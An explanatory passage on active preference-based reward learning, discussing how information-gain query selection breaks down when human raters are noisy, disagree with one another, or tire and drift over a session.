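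Information gain already discounts unreliable answers, since it subtracts the entropy that would remain in the answer if the agent knew the reward. But the agent calculates that entropy from a model of the rater. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap in returns, that all raters share one reward function, and that their reliability stays constant. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the human.

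Suppose that C and D look so strange that the rater responds to only 30% of the gap between them. The rater then picks the better clip 71% of the time instead of 95%, and the information in an answer falls from 0.70 bits to 0.13, slightly less than comparing A with B provides. An agent that doesn't know this will still choose C and D. If the rater prefers C, the agent will raise its probability that u = 2 to 0.93, when it should be 0.62.

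Disagreement between raters causes a different problem. Suppose half the raters value the unknown feature at 2 and the other half at 0. Both groups find C and D easy to compare, but they give opposite answers. One answer for C and one for D cancel out, which returns the agent to its original beliefs, so the same query again appears to be worth 0.70 bits. The agent could keep asking without ever settling on a value of u, because no single value describes both groups. This may have happened with the crowd workers' labels in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*.

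A rater's errors can depend on when they see a clip, because of fatigue and the order of questions. Kaufmann and colleagues describe research in which people became more skilled with practice, but also grew tired, changed their preferences or judged new options against earlier ones. The beginning or end of a video can also influence a rating too much. Collecting more answers will average out random errors but not a bias that most raters share.

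Avoiding near-ties should still help with real raters, because people also find those pairs hard to judge. Savings that depend on comparing two strange or terrible trajectories are less certain, since people must make fine distinctions in unfamiliar situations. Estimating each rater's reliability and asking the most reliable ones could partly help, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that this is hard in practice. Researchers have calibrated raters using questions with known answers, but most tasks that need RLHF have no such answers.
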